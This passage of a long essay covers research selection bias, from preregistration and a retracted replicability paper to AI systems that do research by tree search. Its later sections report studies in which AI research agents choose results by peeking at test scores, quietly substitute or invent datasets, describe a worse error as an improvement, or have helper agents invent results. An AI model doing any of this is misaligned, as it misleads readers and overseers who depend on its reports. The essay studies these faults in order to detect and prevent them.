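Physicists often know what value theory or earlier experiments suggest. They may keep looking for mistakes until a new measurement agrees with that value, which pulls results towards it. In a blind analysis, they hide the result from themselves until they have made all their decisions about how to analyze the data. One method is to shift the result by a secret amount. In the Fermilab experiment that measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, the analysts did not know the exact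 frequency of the experiment's clock until they had finished, so they could not calculate the final value early. Another method is to hide the part of the data where a new particle would appear until the team has fixed its rules for separating signal from background.

It would not help the memory team much if a colleague secretly added 7 points to every score in the exercise group. The team couldn't tell whether the exercise worked, but it could still see that excluding inattentive participants raised the gain by 1.1 points. Shuffling the group labels until the team had settled its analysis would hide that increase too. Neither kind of blinding stops researchers from abandoning a study after seeing the real result, or from correcting a "mistake" they notice only then.

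### Positive results in registered reports

If advance commitment reduces selection, papers that use it should report fewer positive results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They suggest that registered reports have less publication bias, less inflated false-positive rates, or both.

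But registered reports and ordinary papers may test different hypotheses. Researchers have the most to gain from a registered report when a null result is likely and would otherwise be hard to publish, for example when they replicate a doubtful finding. *Registered Reports* (Nosek and Lakens, 2014) introduced 15 early examples of the format, all of them replications. If registered reports test more false hypotheses, they will contain fewer positive results even without any selection in ordinary papers.

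This objection makes the gap hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain the 96%. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, a single test of each would support 96% of them only if the studies had 96% power. With 80% power, which would be high for psychology, the rate would be 80%. Counting partial support as positive, as this comparison did, raises the rate somewhat when a paper tests one hypothesis in several ways. Full reporting would give about 44% if half the hypotheses were true and the studies had 80% power. Selection therefore probably explains a good part of the 52-percentage-point gap, but the gap doesn't measure the size of its effect.

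Other comparisons show smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* describes two that combined registered reports with other preregistered studies. In one, 64% of the preregistered papers had positive results, against 79% of the rest, and the median effect was 0.16, against 0.36. In the other, 48% of the preregistered papers had positive results, against 66% of the rest. These comparisons are open to the same objection. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, partly avoided this objection by comparing papers within one specialist journal, the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. Martin Johnson had introduced a forerunner of the format there in the mid-1970s. From 17 years of papers, they concluded that this early version had helped to reduce questionable practices, but they called their evidence circumstantial.

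### Exploration and departures from the plan

Some psychologists doubt that preregistration improves research and fear that it disrupts progress. A team that decides everything in advance may miss patterns it didn't expect. If the memory team had planned only to compare everyone who did the exercise with everyone who didn't, it might never have noticed that older people seemed to gain more.

Supporters reply that the commitment applies to the planned test and leaves researchers free to explore. Researchers can add analyses to a registered report that they thought of later, and readers can compare these with the approved plan. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour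 and no lower for novelty or creativity. This is a fair answer to the charge that the format produces dull papers, but the study compared only completed work, so it doesn't show whether researchers dropped good ideas because the planning took too long.

The conflict mostly disappears when new data are easy to collect. The memory team can explore its first dataset, notice the finding in retired adults, and preregister a test of it on new participants. Someone who studies past financial crises or a very rare disease may have no second dataset to collect, and can only label the finding as exploratory and leave it to others to test.

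Advocates of preregistration often add that a written plan stops researchers from mistaking hindsight for foresight. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that Hartmut Blank and colleagues challenged this claim in 2026, arguing that the field had taken for granted that researchers show this bias about their own predictions. The statistical case for preregistration doesn't depend on the bias. If the scores had influenced the memory team's choice of group, the p-value would be too small even if every member remembered exactly what they had predicted.

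Preregistration also fails if researchers don't follow the plan. Some departures are sensible, since researchers can't foresee every computer fault, but others may bring selection back. A public plan exposes departures only if somebody compares it with the paper, and most readers never do. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, discusses a paper with a preregistered plan to examine how an effect varied with age and gender, using "ANOVA and/or regressions". The paper reported no such analysis, and the "and/or" would have left the researchers a choice of method anyway. Somebody found the omission by comparing the plan with the paper. Without the plan, readers would not have known that anything was missing.

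### A retracted study of replicability

In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), the psychologist John Protzko and colleagues studied 16 effects using large samples, confirmatory tests, open methods and preregistration. According to the magazine Spiegeloog, 86% of the replications were significant in the expected direction, and the effects kept 97% of their original size. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director was a coauthor, presented the paper in *the reforms are working* as a reply to those who thought that low replicability was inherent in the study of complex social behaviour.

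In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out that the project's registered hypothesis was that studying an effect might cause it to decline, which would have overturned ordinary physics. The data did not support this hypothesis. Protzko and colleagues moved most of those null results to the supplement and built the article around replicability instead, using measures and analyses that they said they had preregistered but had not. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman had earlier searched the project's public files for the missing plan, as *Of course it's preregistered, just give me a sec* (2023) recounts. She found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither seemed to describe the paper's main analysis.

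The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among its reasons (quoted in Hullman, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). In terms of the search tree, the researchers had followed one branch, found nothing, and reported another as if they had planned it. They said they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*).

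Hullman, who also reviewed the paper for the investigation, found a further problem. The paper used "original finding" sometimes for the pilot studies in which the laboratories first noticed an effect and sometimes for the larger confirmatory studies that followed. A laboratory that pursues its most promising pilot has selected partly for luck, but the confirmatory study tests the effect again on new participants, so one would expect later replications to match the confirmatory study whether or not most of the pilot findings were real. Protzko and colleagues told the journal in their *Decline Effect Appeal Letter* (2024) that some of them considered it obvious that rigorous methods lead to high replicability, but that many in the field did not accept this.

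The retraction shows that calling a paper "preregistered" gives no protection when the plan covers a different analysis. It doesn't show that the 16 effects were false or that preregistration is useless. Hullman came to think that such research can do harm by suggesting that a few simple rituals produce solid science. Gelman, commenting on the post, agreed that preregistration can't turn bad science into good, but thought it could help indirectly, because researchers have less reason to run sloppy studies if they can't easily get impressive results from them. He also noted that many published papers have similar faults and are never retracted. Two reviewers of the retracted paper had complained before publication about the lack of detail on the pilots, but the journal accepted the paper anyway.

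## AI systems that do research by tree search

Researchers seldom record the branches they drop, so outsiders have to infer them from plans, questionnaires or leftover files. A tree-search program has to store its attempts because it uses them to choose the next one. Several programs now do research this way in machine learning, where an experiment is a piece of code and another attempt takes little effort.

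### From a topic to a paper

The AI Scientist-v2 (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) is a system that takes a broad topic and produces a finished paper, using language models at every step. It first writes short research proposals and searches a database of papers to check that they are new. It then explores a proposal through a tree of experiments.

Each node of the tree is one experiment. It contains the written plan, the code, the running time, the scores or the error message, the graphs, comments from language models, and a label, "buggy" or "non-buggy". The scores can come from three parts of the data. Machine-learning researchers train a program on the training set and compare versions of it on the validation set. They should use the test set only once, to measure the version they have chosen.

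The tree grows by repeating four steps.

1. A language model writes a plan and the code for an experiment, and the system runs the code for up to an hour.
2. If the code crashes, the system labels the node buggy and keeps the error message. If it runs, the system draws graphs, and a model that can read images checks them. A fault such as a missing legend also makes the node buggy.
3. The system picks several nodes to extend at the same time. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy node. Otherwise it picks the most promising working node, which a language model chooses by looking at the scores, the course of the training and the quality of the graphs.
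4. For each node picked, a language model writes a child, which is a repaired or improved version of the experiment.

The system goes through this cycle in four stages. It builds a working prototype, tunes settings such as how fast the network learns, tests the research idea, and removes or varies parts of the method to see which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, which becomes the root of the next stage's tree. The default limits are 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, or 57 in all. The system then summarises the results, drafts a paper and revises it. The whole process takes up to 15 hours.

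*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) shows part of a real search tree. The research topic was how to stop image-recognition programs from relying on shortcuts, such as telling digits apart by their colour. At the first node, the system built a set of coloured digits. At later nodes, it fixed a crash, added photographs of faces, balanced the colours, and added photographs of birds.

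A language model picks the winner at each stage of this search by its own judgement, so nobody has written down how much weight each score gets. Each stage also starts from the previous winner and can inherit its lucky errors. As a partial safeguard, the system reruns each stage's winner with different random starting values and reports the average. The developers call these reruns replications, but they all use the same data, so averaging them removes luck from the starting values but not from the choice of test examples.

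### Simpler and broader searches

AIDE also grows a tree, but it scores each node with a single number, such as validation accuracy, and alternates between improving the best node and repairing failed ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to mutate programs in several separate populations. It keeps good programs of different kinds so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, works on one program at a time. It keeps a change if the validation score improves and undoes it otherwise, so its tree is a single path with many abandoned one-step branches.

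*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six such agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used the same language model and code editor, so they differed mainly in how they chose what to try. Each agent had 100 attempts to improve an existing program, and it ran each task three times from the start. It saw only validation scores. At the end, the benchmark measured the version with the best validation score once, on test data the agent had never seen. OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, represented the evolutionary approach.

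| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement on test data | Average gap between validation and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in stages | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if it helps | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | Improves the best node or repairs a failed one | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Follows each idea separately, without branching | 0.132 | 0.036 |
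| AIRA | Tree search that also favours rarely tried branches | 0.132 | 0.040 |

Improvements are given as fractions of a task's full scale, so 0.19 would mean 19 percentage points on a task measured by accuracy. The simplest method did about as well as the most elaborate one. Autoresearch did best on tasks where small changes often helped, and it stalled where most changes failed. The AI Scientist v2 started slowly but made 30% of its gains in the second half of the search, compared with 19% for Autoresearch.

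Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent, which begins like Autoresearch and branches out once it stops improving. It scored 0.208, the highest of the seven. But they designed it after seeing how the others had done and tried it on the same 18 tasks, so it still needs testing on new tasks. They also checked 12 measures of search behaviour for a correlation with final performance and found four significant correlations. Only the two measures of early progress meet the Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests, which is about 0.004. The evidence that good agents search far from the starting program (p = 0.039) and in few directions (p = 0.011) is therefore weaker.

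The last column of the table gives a rough upper limit on how much 100 rounds of selection inflated the validation scores. It averages the size of the gap in either direction, so the average overstatement can't be much larger. It could be slightly larger because a program that did worse than the original counts as no improvement. The average gap is 13% of the average improvement for The AI Scientist v2 and about 30% for OpenEvolve and AIRA. The reported improvements don't include this inflation because they come from the sealed test data.

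### Five candidates with inverted test scores

The organisers of that benchmark hid the test scores from the agents. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines what such systems do when they can see the scores. It studies The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that goes from a literature review to a finished paper.

They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the language models' training data. Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol has a shape and a colour. A hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted, for example "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The AI system has to develop a program that learns to predict whether a row is accepted from 20,000 examples, with 5,000 more for validation and 10,000 for testing.

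Each system carried out 20 research projects on this task. From the logs of each project, the researchers took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They showed the five to the system's scoring step and recorded which one it chose. Then they reversed only the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Ten repetitions per project gave 200 choices for each system in each condition.

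| Rank in training and validation | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, inverted | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both chose differently in the two conditions, which they would not have done if they had ignored test scores. In the first condition, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate that was worst in training, but in the second it did so 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory shifted less, picking the candidate that was best in training 78.5% of the time in the first condition and 43.5% in the second.

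Luo and colleagues compare this to p-hacking. The comparison is fair if the system reports the winning candidate's test score as though it had measured that score after choosing the candidate. Choosing by test score is defensible in itself, since this test set was twice the size of the validation set, but the winning score is then subject to the winner's curse.

The experiment tested how the systems choose among candidates, but it did not measure how much their papers overstate results. On this task the overstatement would be small. An accuracy of 80% measured on 10,000 items has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so the best of five equally good candidates would overstate its accuracy by about half a point if their errors were independent. With 100 test items, the overstatement would be nearly 5 points. The researchers also gave logged candidates to the scoring step instead of observing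 the choice in complete runs. A real search would seldom produce a program that does badly in training and validation but best on the test.

The study covers two systems from 2025 and one kind of task. The researchers also had to replace the model that writes code for The AI Scientist v2, because its provider had retired it. Newer or private systems may choose differently.

### Faults they looked for and did not find

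The same researchers tested whether the systems use test data in training. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could score only 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the test labels had been used in training. They found no evidence of this.

The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five of its 20 runs, three times with a score of 100%. In those five runs it had used only a sample of the data or made up a dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory substituted data in two of 20 runs and didn't disclose this in either paper. A score of 100% is 20 or 30 points too high when the maximum possible is 80% or 70%, whereas picking the best of five adds only about half a point. For these two systems, undisclosed changes to the data may therefore be the more serious problem.

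They also did not find deliberate misuse of metrics. They gave the systems two equally sensible measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours, and added errors that made one of them look worse. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, including the ten where it looked worse. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often using others instead. These choices are arbitrary, but they don't seem to depend on the results.

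In a further test, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of its selections, whatever the order. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the datasets when it could see the best previous score on each, and 18% when it could not. Choosing by list position is a poor method, but it favours no particular result. Preferring easy datasets can make a method look better than it is, even though the system chooses them before running any experiment.

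### Counting attempts and sealing the test data

Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect selection by test score in 200 research projects, half of which had this fault. Given only the paper, the model was right 53.5% of the time, close to chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time. The share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%, while its false alarm rate changed little, from 25% to 27%. Averaged over all four faults in the study, accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. The systems produced too few cases of peeking and metric misuse, so the researchers planted these faults in existing projects.

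Even with the logs, this auditor would be unreliable in many settings. Suppose one in ten automated papers reports a result selected by test score. Out of 1,000 papers, the audit would flag 67 of the 100 faulty ones and 243 of the other 900, so only 22% of the flagged papers would be faulty. A flag is a reason for someone to read the log. A better model might be more accurate.

A reader can answer some questions without such a judgement. A complete log gives the number of experiments and all their scores, so the reader can work out how far the reported result is above the rest. Miao and colleagues used logs this way to see when agents with opposing beliefs began to diverge.

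Making attempts easier still worsens selection bias, because it increases their number. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, going from five candidates to 57 raises the amount by which the best score is expected to exceed its true value from 1.2 standard errors to 2.3. But it also becomes easier to repeat the winner on new data. Another advantage over a human team is that a program's operators can keep the test data on a computer the program can't access. If they then test only the final version, as Zou and colleagues did, selection during the search can't inflate the test score.

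Sealed data protects against this bias only within a single run. An operator who starts the system eight times and publishes the run with the best test score reintroduces the bias, and the log of the published run doesn't record the other seven. Sealed data also doesn't help if the system substitutes an easier dataset of its own and the operators accept the score.

### How agents handled negative results

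A system that selects for attractive results can be expected to hide or reinterpret its failures, and an early one sometimes did. The first version of The AI Scientist wrote a paper in which an error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093, and it described the rise as a 3.3% improvement.

The more recent *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite habit. The study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model for tables of data could detect that new data differ from the old. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the language model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the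 results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Before the experiment, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick. The logs showed no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Both agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the claims failed the tests. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent caught the error before the final draft. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with another company's model, that agent also wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

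However, the agents gave up on ideas too easily. In the second project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours after small tests on artificial data, although it had more than 100 hours left. A search that drops every branch after one small test will lose good ideas as well as bad ones. The agent reported its failures honestly but then argued that no such detector could exist, which its evidence could not support. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap".

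The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and did not let the agents report that they had no answer. Even if the agents hid nothing, their choices may still have depended on the data. David Africa, who graded the other paper, thought its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited.

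### Three papers sent to a workshop

Demonstrations of AI research also report selected paths. The AI Scientist v2 became known in 2025, when one of three papers it had written scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. People did not edit the papers, but they chose which ones to submit. Yamada and colleagues report that the system proposed about 40 ideas, and that the team picked three, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea.

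Fuller counts published later show that the system had generated 161 ideas. The three chosen ideas took 30 experimental attempts and 37 manuscripts. The paper that did well was one of 24 manuscripts on its idea.

The published accounts give different reasons for the choice of manuscripts. Lu and colleagues say that the idea had to fit the workshop, the code had to run and do what it should, and the manuscript had to have the correct format. Yamada and colleagues mention coherence and scientific quality. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), a post by Sakana AI, the company that led the project, says the team submitted the three manuscripts it thought were best. Nobody seems to have chosen papers for positive results. The accepted paper reported that a new training method had failed to help, which suited a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's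 Not Better". But reviewers judge scientific quality, so picking the best manuscripts raised the chance that they would accept one.

Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with many others, at greater cost. That is a good defence of the claim that the system can write a paper that passes review, which is all Yamada and colleagues wanted to show. They left the success rate for later work.

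One acceptance from three submissions is weak evidence of how often the system's papers would be accepted. The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions. If each of the three papers had only a 20% chance, there would still be a 49% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana AI acknowledges that the acceptance was never final, because the team had agreed to withdraw the paper and the organisers skipped the last stage of review. The team also examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. The two reviews that the team had permission to publish don't mention this overlap.

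The team reported both rejections and said it had submitted to no other venue, but others may be less open. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many cheap papers, announce the acceptances and never disclose the rest.

Some newer projects publish more of the search. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes a coding agent that chooses its own question and carries it through to a paper. The project published five of these papers with their plans, event records, reviews and code. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop and below the standard of a main conference, but nobody has checked those ratings against human decisions. During development, the project found that one or two sentences of instruction changed the kind of research the agent produced. The project's list of released material covers the five papers but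 doesn't include those earlier runs.

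## Publishing the whole search instead of one path

Preregistration, replication and sealed test data help readers who can't see the unreported branches, but publishing those branches is a more direct remedy. The memory team would release all twelve analyses and any designs it had abandoned, with its reasons for each choice. Until recently, someone would have had to write all this up by hand. When researchers work with AI agents, the agents' transcripts now record much of it automatically, and several proposals from 2026 build on this.

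### Who would use the record

A reader could use the full record to judge how the team selected its result, by counting the analyses, comparing their estimates and checking when the team settled on one. (Logs also helped an AI auditor to detect selected results, though not reliably.)

Publishing the whole search could help other researchers avoid repeating the team's failures. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues point out in *Ending publication bias* (2025) that people who don't know about earlier null results spend time and money on similar experiments. If many retired adults misheard the digits in the test, the next team would want to know before recruiting anyone.

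*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) tested this second benefit on AI agents. A first group of agents tried to simulate several kinds of wave, producing 43 records of failures and 15 of successes. New agents then worked on three further problems of the same type. They solved none without the records, one with only the successes, and all three with only the failures. Three problems are too few to give a reliable success rate, but a plausible explanation for the difference is that methods that work on one set of equations can break down on a related set, and the records of failures showed where this happened. The benefit was smaller on a standard set of scientific coding tasks, where a record of one failed attempt raised the pass rate from 31.6% to 36.8%, while retrying without a record left it unchanged.

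### Why journals of negative results achieved little

Publishers have tried before to get failures into print. The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* opened in 2002 and published its last volume in 2017. It published around 200 papers, or about 13 a year, according to Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay on an investment firm's website. The publisher said the journal had served its purpose because other journals now accepted null results. *Negative results* lists at least four similar journals as discontinued.

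*Let's get negative about scholarly publishing* (Occam's Typewriter, 2025) reports that almost all scientists agree null results are worth sharing, but that they struggle to publish them. Curry and colleagues call past efforts to change this "fragmentary and largely unsuccessful", partly because null studies tend to get harsher reviews and fewer citations, and promotion committees often reward publication in prestigious journals. Researchers who lose faith in an idea also tend to stop before checking the failure as carefully as they would check a success, so writing it up would mean more work on something they have given up. Of 215 neuroscience journals, 180 do not explicitly welcome null studies, and only 14 seem to accept them without extra conditions.

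Even a thriving journal of negative results would do little about selection within a study. The eleven analyses that the memory team left out would never be published as a separate paper, and if they were, someone reading about the 4-point gain might not find it. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (Samsonau, 2026) makes a related criticism, that each reform has created another kind of finished publication. If researchers kept an open record of the whole project, it would already include the failures, and nobody would have to publish them separately.

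### A research record for AI readers

The most developed proposal comes from Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. Like Medawar, whom they cite, they object that a paper turns a branching process into a linear story. They would replace the paper with an Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), a four-layer folder of files that AI agents can search and run.

- The logic layer contains the question, the claims, what would refute each claim, and the plans for testing them.
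- The code layer contains the programs and their settings, with the reasons for each setting.
- The exploration graph records what the researchers tried, including what they abandoned.
- The evidence layer contains the exact results. It is separate so that an agent can check a claim without seeing the answer it is supposed to get.

The exploration graph has five kinds of entry. The table shows what the memory team might record.

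| Entry | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the researchers want to know | Does the exercise raise test scores? |
| Decision | The choice, the alternatives and the evidence | Exclude inattentive participants; the alternative was to keep everyone |
| Experiment | The result and the claim it bears on | Word recall in retired adults: a gain of 4 points |
| Dead end | The hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson | Students would gain on the digit test; they scored 1 point lower |
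| Change of direction | What prompted it and why | From students to retired adults, after seeing both groups' scores |

Each entry sits beneath the one that led to it and can also link to entries on other branches, so the graph can show branches that merge. After each working session, an AI program reads the transcript, records the important events as entries, and marks whether each idea came from a person or the AI.

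Another program converts existing papers into ARAs, but it can't recover failures that the authors never mentioned. Its instructions forbid inventing results but require at least one dead end in every graph, so the program would have to break one of these rules if a paper mentioned no dead ends.

Liu and colleagues kept an ARA of their own project, and the extracts they print show what such a record can add. In one decision entry, they choose a three-layer design over a four-layer one, although the published design has four layers. Another extract bears on how they selected tasks for an experiment that compares agents on five of a benchmark's seven tasks. They say they left out a sixth because the earlier AI runs on it were too sparse to provide useful failures. But a session note from 26 March records that they had already tried a version of the experiment on that task, and that the agent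 with the ARA had lost, scoring 0.644 against 0.806. Their reason for dropping the task may be good, but with the note, readers can ask whether they would also have dropped it after a win.

### How much recorded failures contributed

The first experiment tested how well AI agents could answer 450 questions about 23 machine-learning papers and seven research tasks. Some agents had the ARA. Others had the conventional materials, which were the paper and any public code, or an AI-written paper for tasks without a paper. Accuracy was 72.4% with the conventional materials and 93.7% with the ARA. The last column of the table shows how much each of the three types of question contributed to this gain of 21.3 percentage points.

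| Type of question | Number | Conventional | ARA | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the paper reports | 300 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 9.9 points |
| Settings and other details | 115 | 67.8% | 92.6% | 6.3 points |
| Failures and rejected options | 35 | 15.7% | 81.4% | 5.1 points |

Recorded failures therefore account for about a quarter of the gain. Even that is unsurprising, since the conventional materials contained almost no information about failures. The rest came from better documentation, and only partly from the ARA format. When Liu and colleagues built the ARAs for the 23 papers, they also used experts' checklists of the information needed to reproduce each paper. The other agents didn't have these checklists. The checklists should matter least for the 230 questions about what those papers report, where the gain was 6.9 points.

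In the second experiment, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 of the papers. Their average success rate, weighted toward harder tasks, rose from 57.4% to 64.4% with the ARA. The ARA did better on eight papers and worse on two, with five ties. The agents received the other three layers but not the exploration graph, so most or all of the 7-point gain must have come from documentation. The checklists are a problem here too, because the AI judge scored the agents against checklist requirements.

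The third experiment was a better test of whether recording failures helps. On each of five tasks, two agents had up to eight hours to improve on the same existing solution. One had a paper describing the solution, and the other had an ARA that also recorded earlier agents' failed attempts to beat it. The agent with the ARA made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. In one task, the agents had to get an older language model to solve programming problems in Rust. The agent with the ARA decided after 9 minutes to write a library of solutions by hand, an idea the other reached after 395 minutes. With one run per agent on each task, finishing ahead on three of five is very weak evidence that the records improve the final result, but there is better evidence that they save time at the start.

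Liu and colleagues also analysed 24,008 recorded AI runs on 228 tasks and found that failed runs made up 90.2% of the cost. Publishing failures would save less than that. A run counted as failed if it fell short of a reference score, even if it made some progress, and Liu and colleagues say that this was "not wasted research effort". The effort is wasted only when a later agent repeats it. Some agents would also fail at a hard task however many earlier failures they had read about. Part of the cost came from runs that rediscovered other agents' solutions, which a record of successes would do more to prevent.

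### Open histories, XScientist and tRRRacer

Samsonau wants scientists to work as open-source programmers do, with every change on public record from the start. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could copy the project up to that point and continue differently. For example, a critic who would have kept the inattentive participants could branch off from the memory team's project before they were excluded, and everyone could see where the two versions diverged. Samsonau also argues that reproducibility would no longer be a separate question, since anyone could follow the record. That is true of rerunning an analysis, but replication on new data would matter as much as before.

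*XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes software that keeps such a history for AI research systems. It stores each hypothesis, attempt and result as a separate object that nobody can overwrite. A correction adds a new object linked to the old one, so a failed attempt stays visible after a later one succeeds. The software can export the history as an ARA. Luo notes that it can't recover events that weren't recorded, and that passing its integrity checks doesn't make a claim true.

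Both proposals assume that keeping records is easy. *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research* (Rogers, Akbaba and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by human researchers to do it. They built a tool called tRRRacer and used it on four of their own projects, most of them about designing ways to display data. They stored sketches, emails and meeting notes, then linked them into threads that each followed one idea. One thread begins with the first brainstorming about having software suggest starting points in a large set of project notes, and ends with the reasons they abandoned the plan.

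Rogers and colleagues found the work very time-consuming. Threads they made during a project were usually superficial, because they couldn't yet tell which ideas would matter. They also never found a satisfactory way to protect the privacy of people in their records. They still collect and label such material, mostly for their own use, but say they "would not build tRRRacer again". Liu and colleagues may be right that recording takes almost no effort when an AI agent is present throughout, but much research is done without an agent present throughout.

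### In defence of the short paper

Reading the records also takes time. Liu and colleagues' ARA for their own project has 94 entries in its exploration graph and notes on 36 working sessions. Few people could read that much for every paper they consult, and reviewers are already busy.

A paper also makes an argument, which a folder of records may not do. To write a paper, researchers must decide what their evidence supports and which objections to answer. SciELO's *The Future of the Scientific Article in the Age of AI* recalls the adage that "to write is to think", and warns that dividing articles into small verifiable units may lose the synthesis that connects them. Readers given only 94 entries would have to assemble the argument themselves.

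Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification also favors the short paper, but it only supports leaving out how the team got its idea. The other eleven analyses are evidence, like Lab B's unpublished studies.

Liu and colleagues reply that nobody needs to read the whole record, because an AI agent can read it and prepare a version for each reader. Other tools help people inspect such records directly. *Atlas* (2026), for example, is an interface for reviewing long AI runs, and users in its evaluation were asked whether they could tell which directions the agent had considered but not pursued. These tools should make long records more useful, but an AI summary is also a selection, and readers of different summaries may understand the researchers' claims differently. A short paper gives every reader the same claims to criticise, and its authors have to answer for them.

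### Objections to full records

A record can be as selective as a paper. Researchers can try an analysis outside the logged system, or tidy the log once they know the result. Air Street Press expects this to happen as soon as anyone starts scoring the records. In an ARA, a program also selects which events to keep. Saving the original transcripts and dating each entry before the result is known makes tidying harder, but it doesn't stop researchers from running analyses without logging them. Rogers and colleagues accept that their threads are curated stories, and answer that all research reporting is curated too. That is fair, but it means a record gives only a minimum count of what the researchers tried.

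Much of the thinking behind research is never recorded. Biologists discuss experiments in corridors and at the bench, and the results may arrive weeks later somewhere else. This is often less of a problem for judging selection, because researchers must compute twelve results before they can pick the best one, and computers can record that automatically. But a member of the memory team could glance at the two groups' averages and suggest testing the retired adults without leaving any trace. Records also can't show how an untried option would have turned out. Air Street Press suggests that funders set aside a little money for labs to sometimes run the option they rejected.

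Publishing failures also helps rivals. If the memory team spent six months finding out that its digit test was useless, a competing lab could read the record and skip those months, while the memory team got little credit for the warning. Samsonau's plan makes this worse, because researchers would share their latest thinking every week. Most teams would lose much less if they released the record along with the paper, and they could use other teams' records in return. But a lab that does this before its rivals do helps them and gets no records back, so funders or journals would probably have to require it. Some material, such as interviews and medical data, should stay private regardless.

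Finally, recorded failures can discourage people or AI systems from trying something new. In the third experiment, the agent with the ARA led early on all five tasks but lost on two. In one of those two, which was to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, the agent without the failure record won after noticing that the input numbers were small enough to compress, which nobody had tried in the recorded runs. The agent with the record briefly considered compression but kept to a design recommended in the record. When Liu and colleagues repeated the two tasks with an older, weaker model, the agent with the record won both. They suggest that the records help most when an agent couldn't have found something better alone, but this is still a guess because there were so few runs.

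One proposal is to hide parts of the record from capable agents, or to label each failure with the model that produced it, since a stronger model might succeed. A researcher could also think about the problem before opening the record. Entries that explain why something failed would help too. According to Air Street Press, a study of 234 negative results in leading medical journals found that only 30% discussed statistical power. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a treatment failed or the study was too small to detect its effect.

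### A short paper with a disclosure statement

Authors can keep the short paper and add a paragraph that says how many alternatives they tried, how they chose the one they report, and where readers can find the rest. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement already asks for the first two. The memory team could write:

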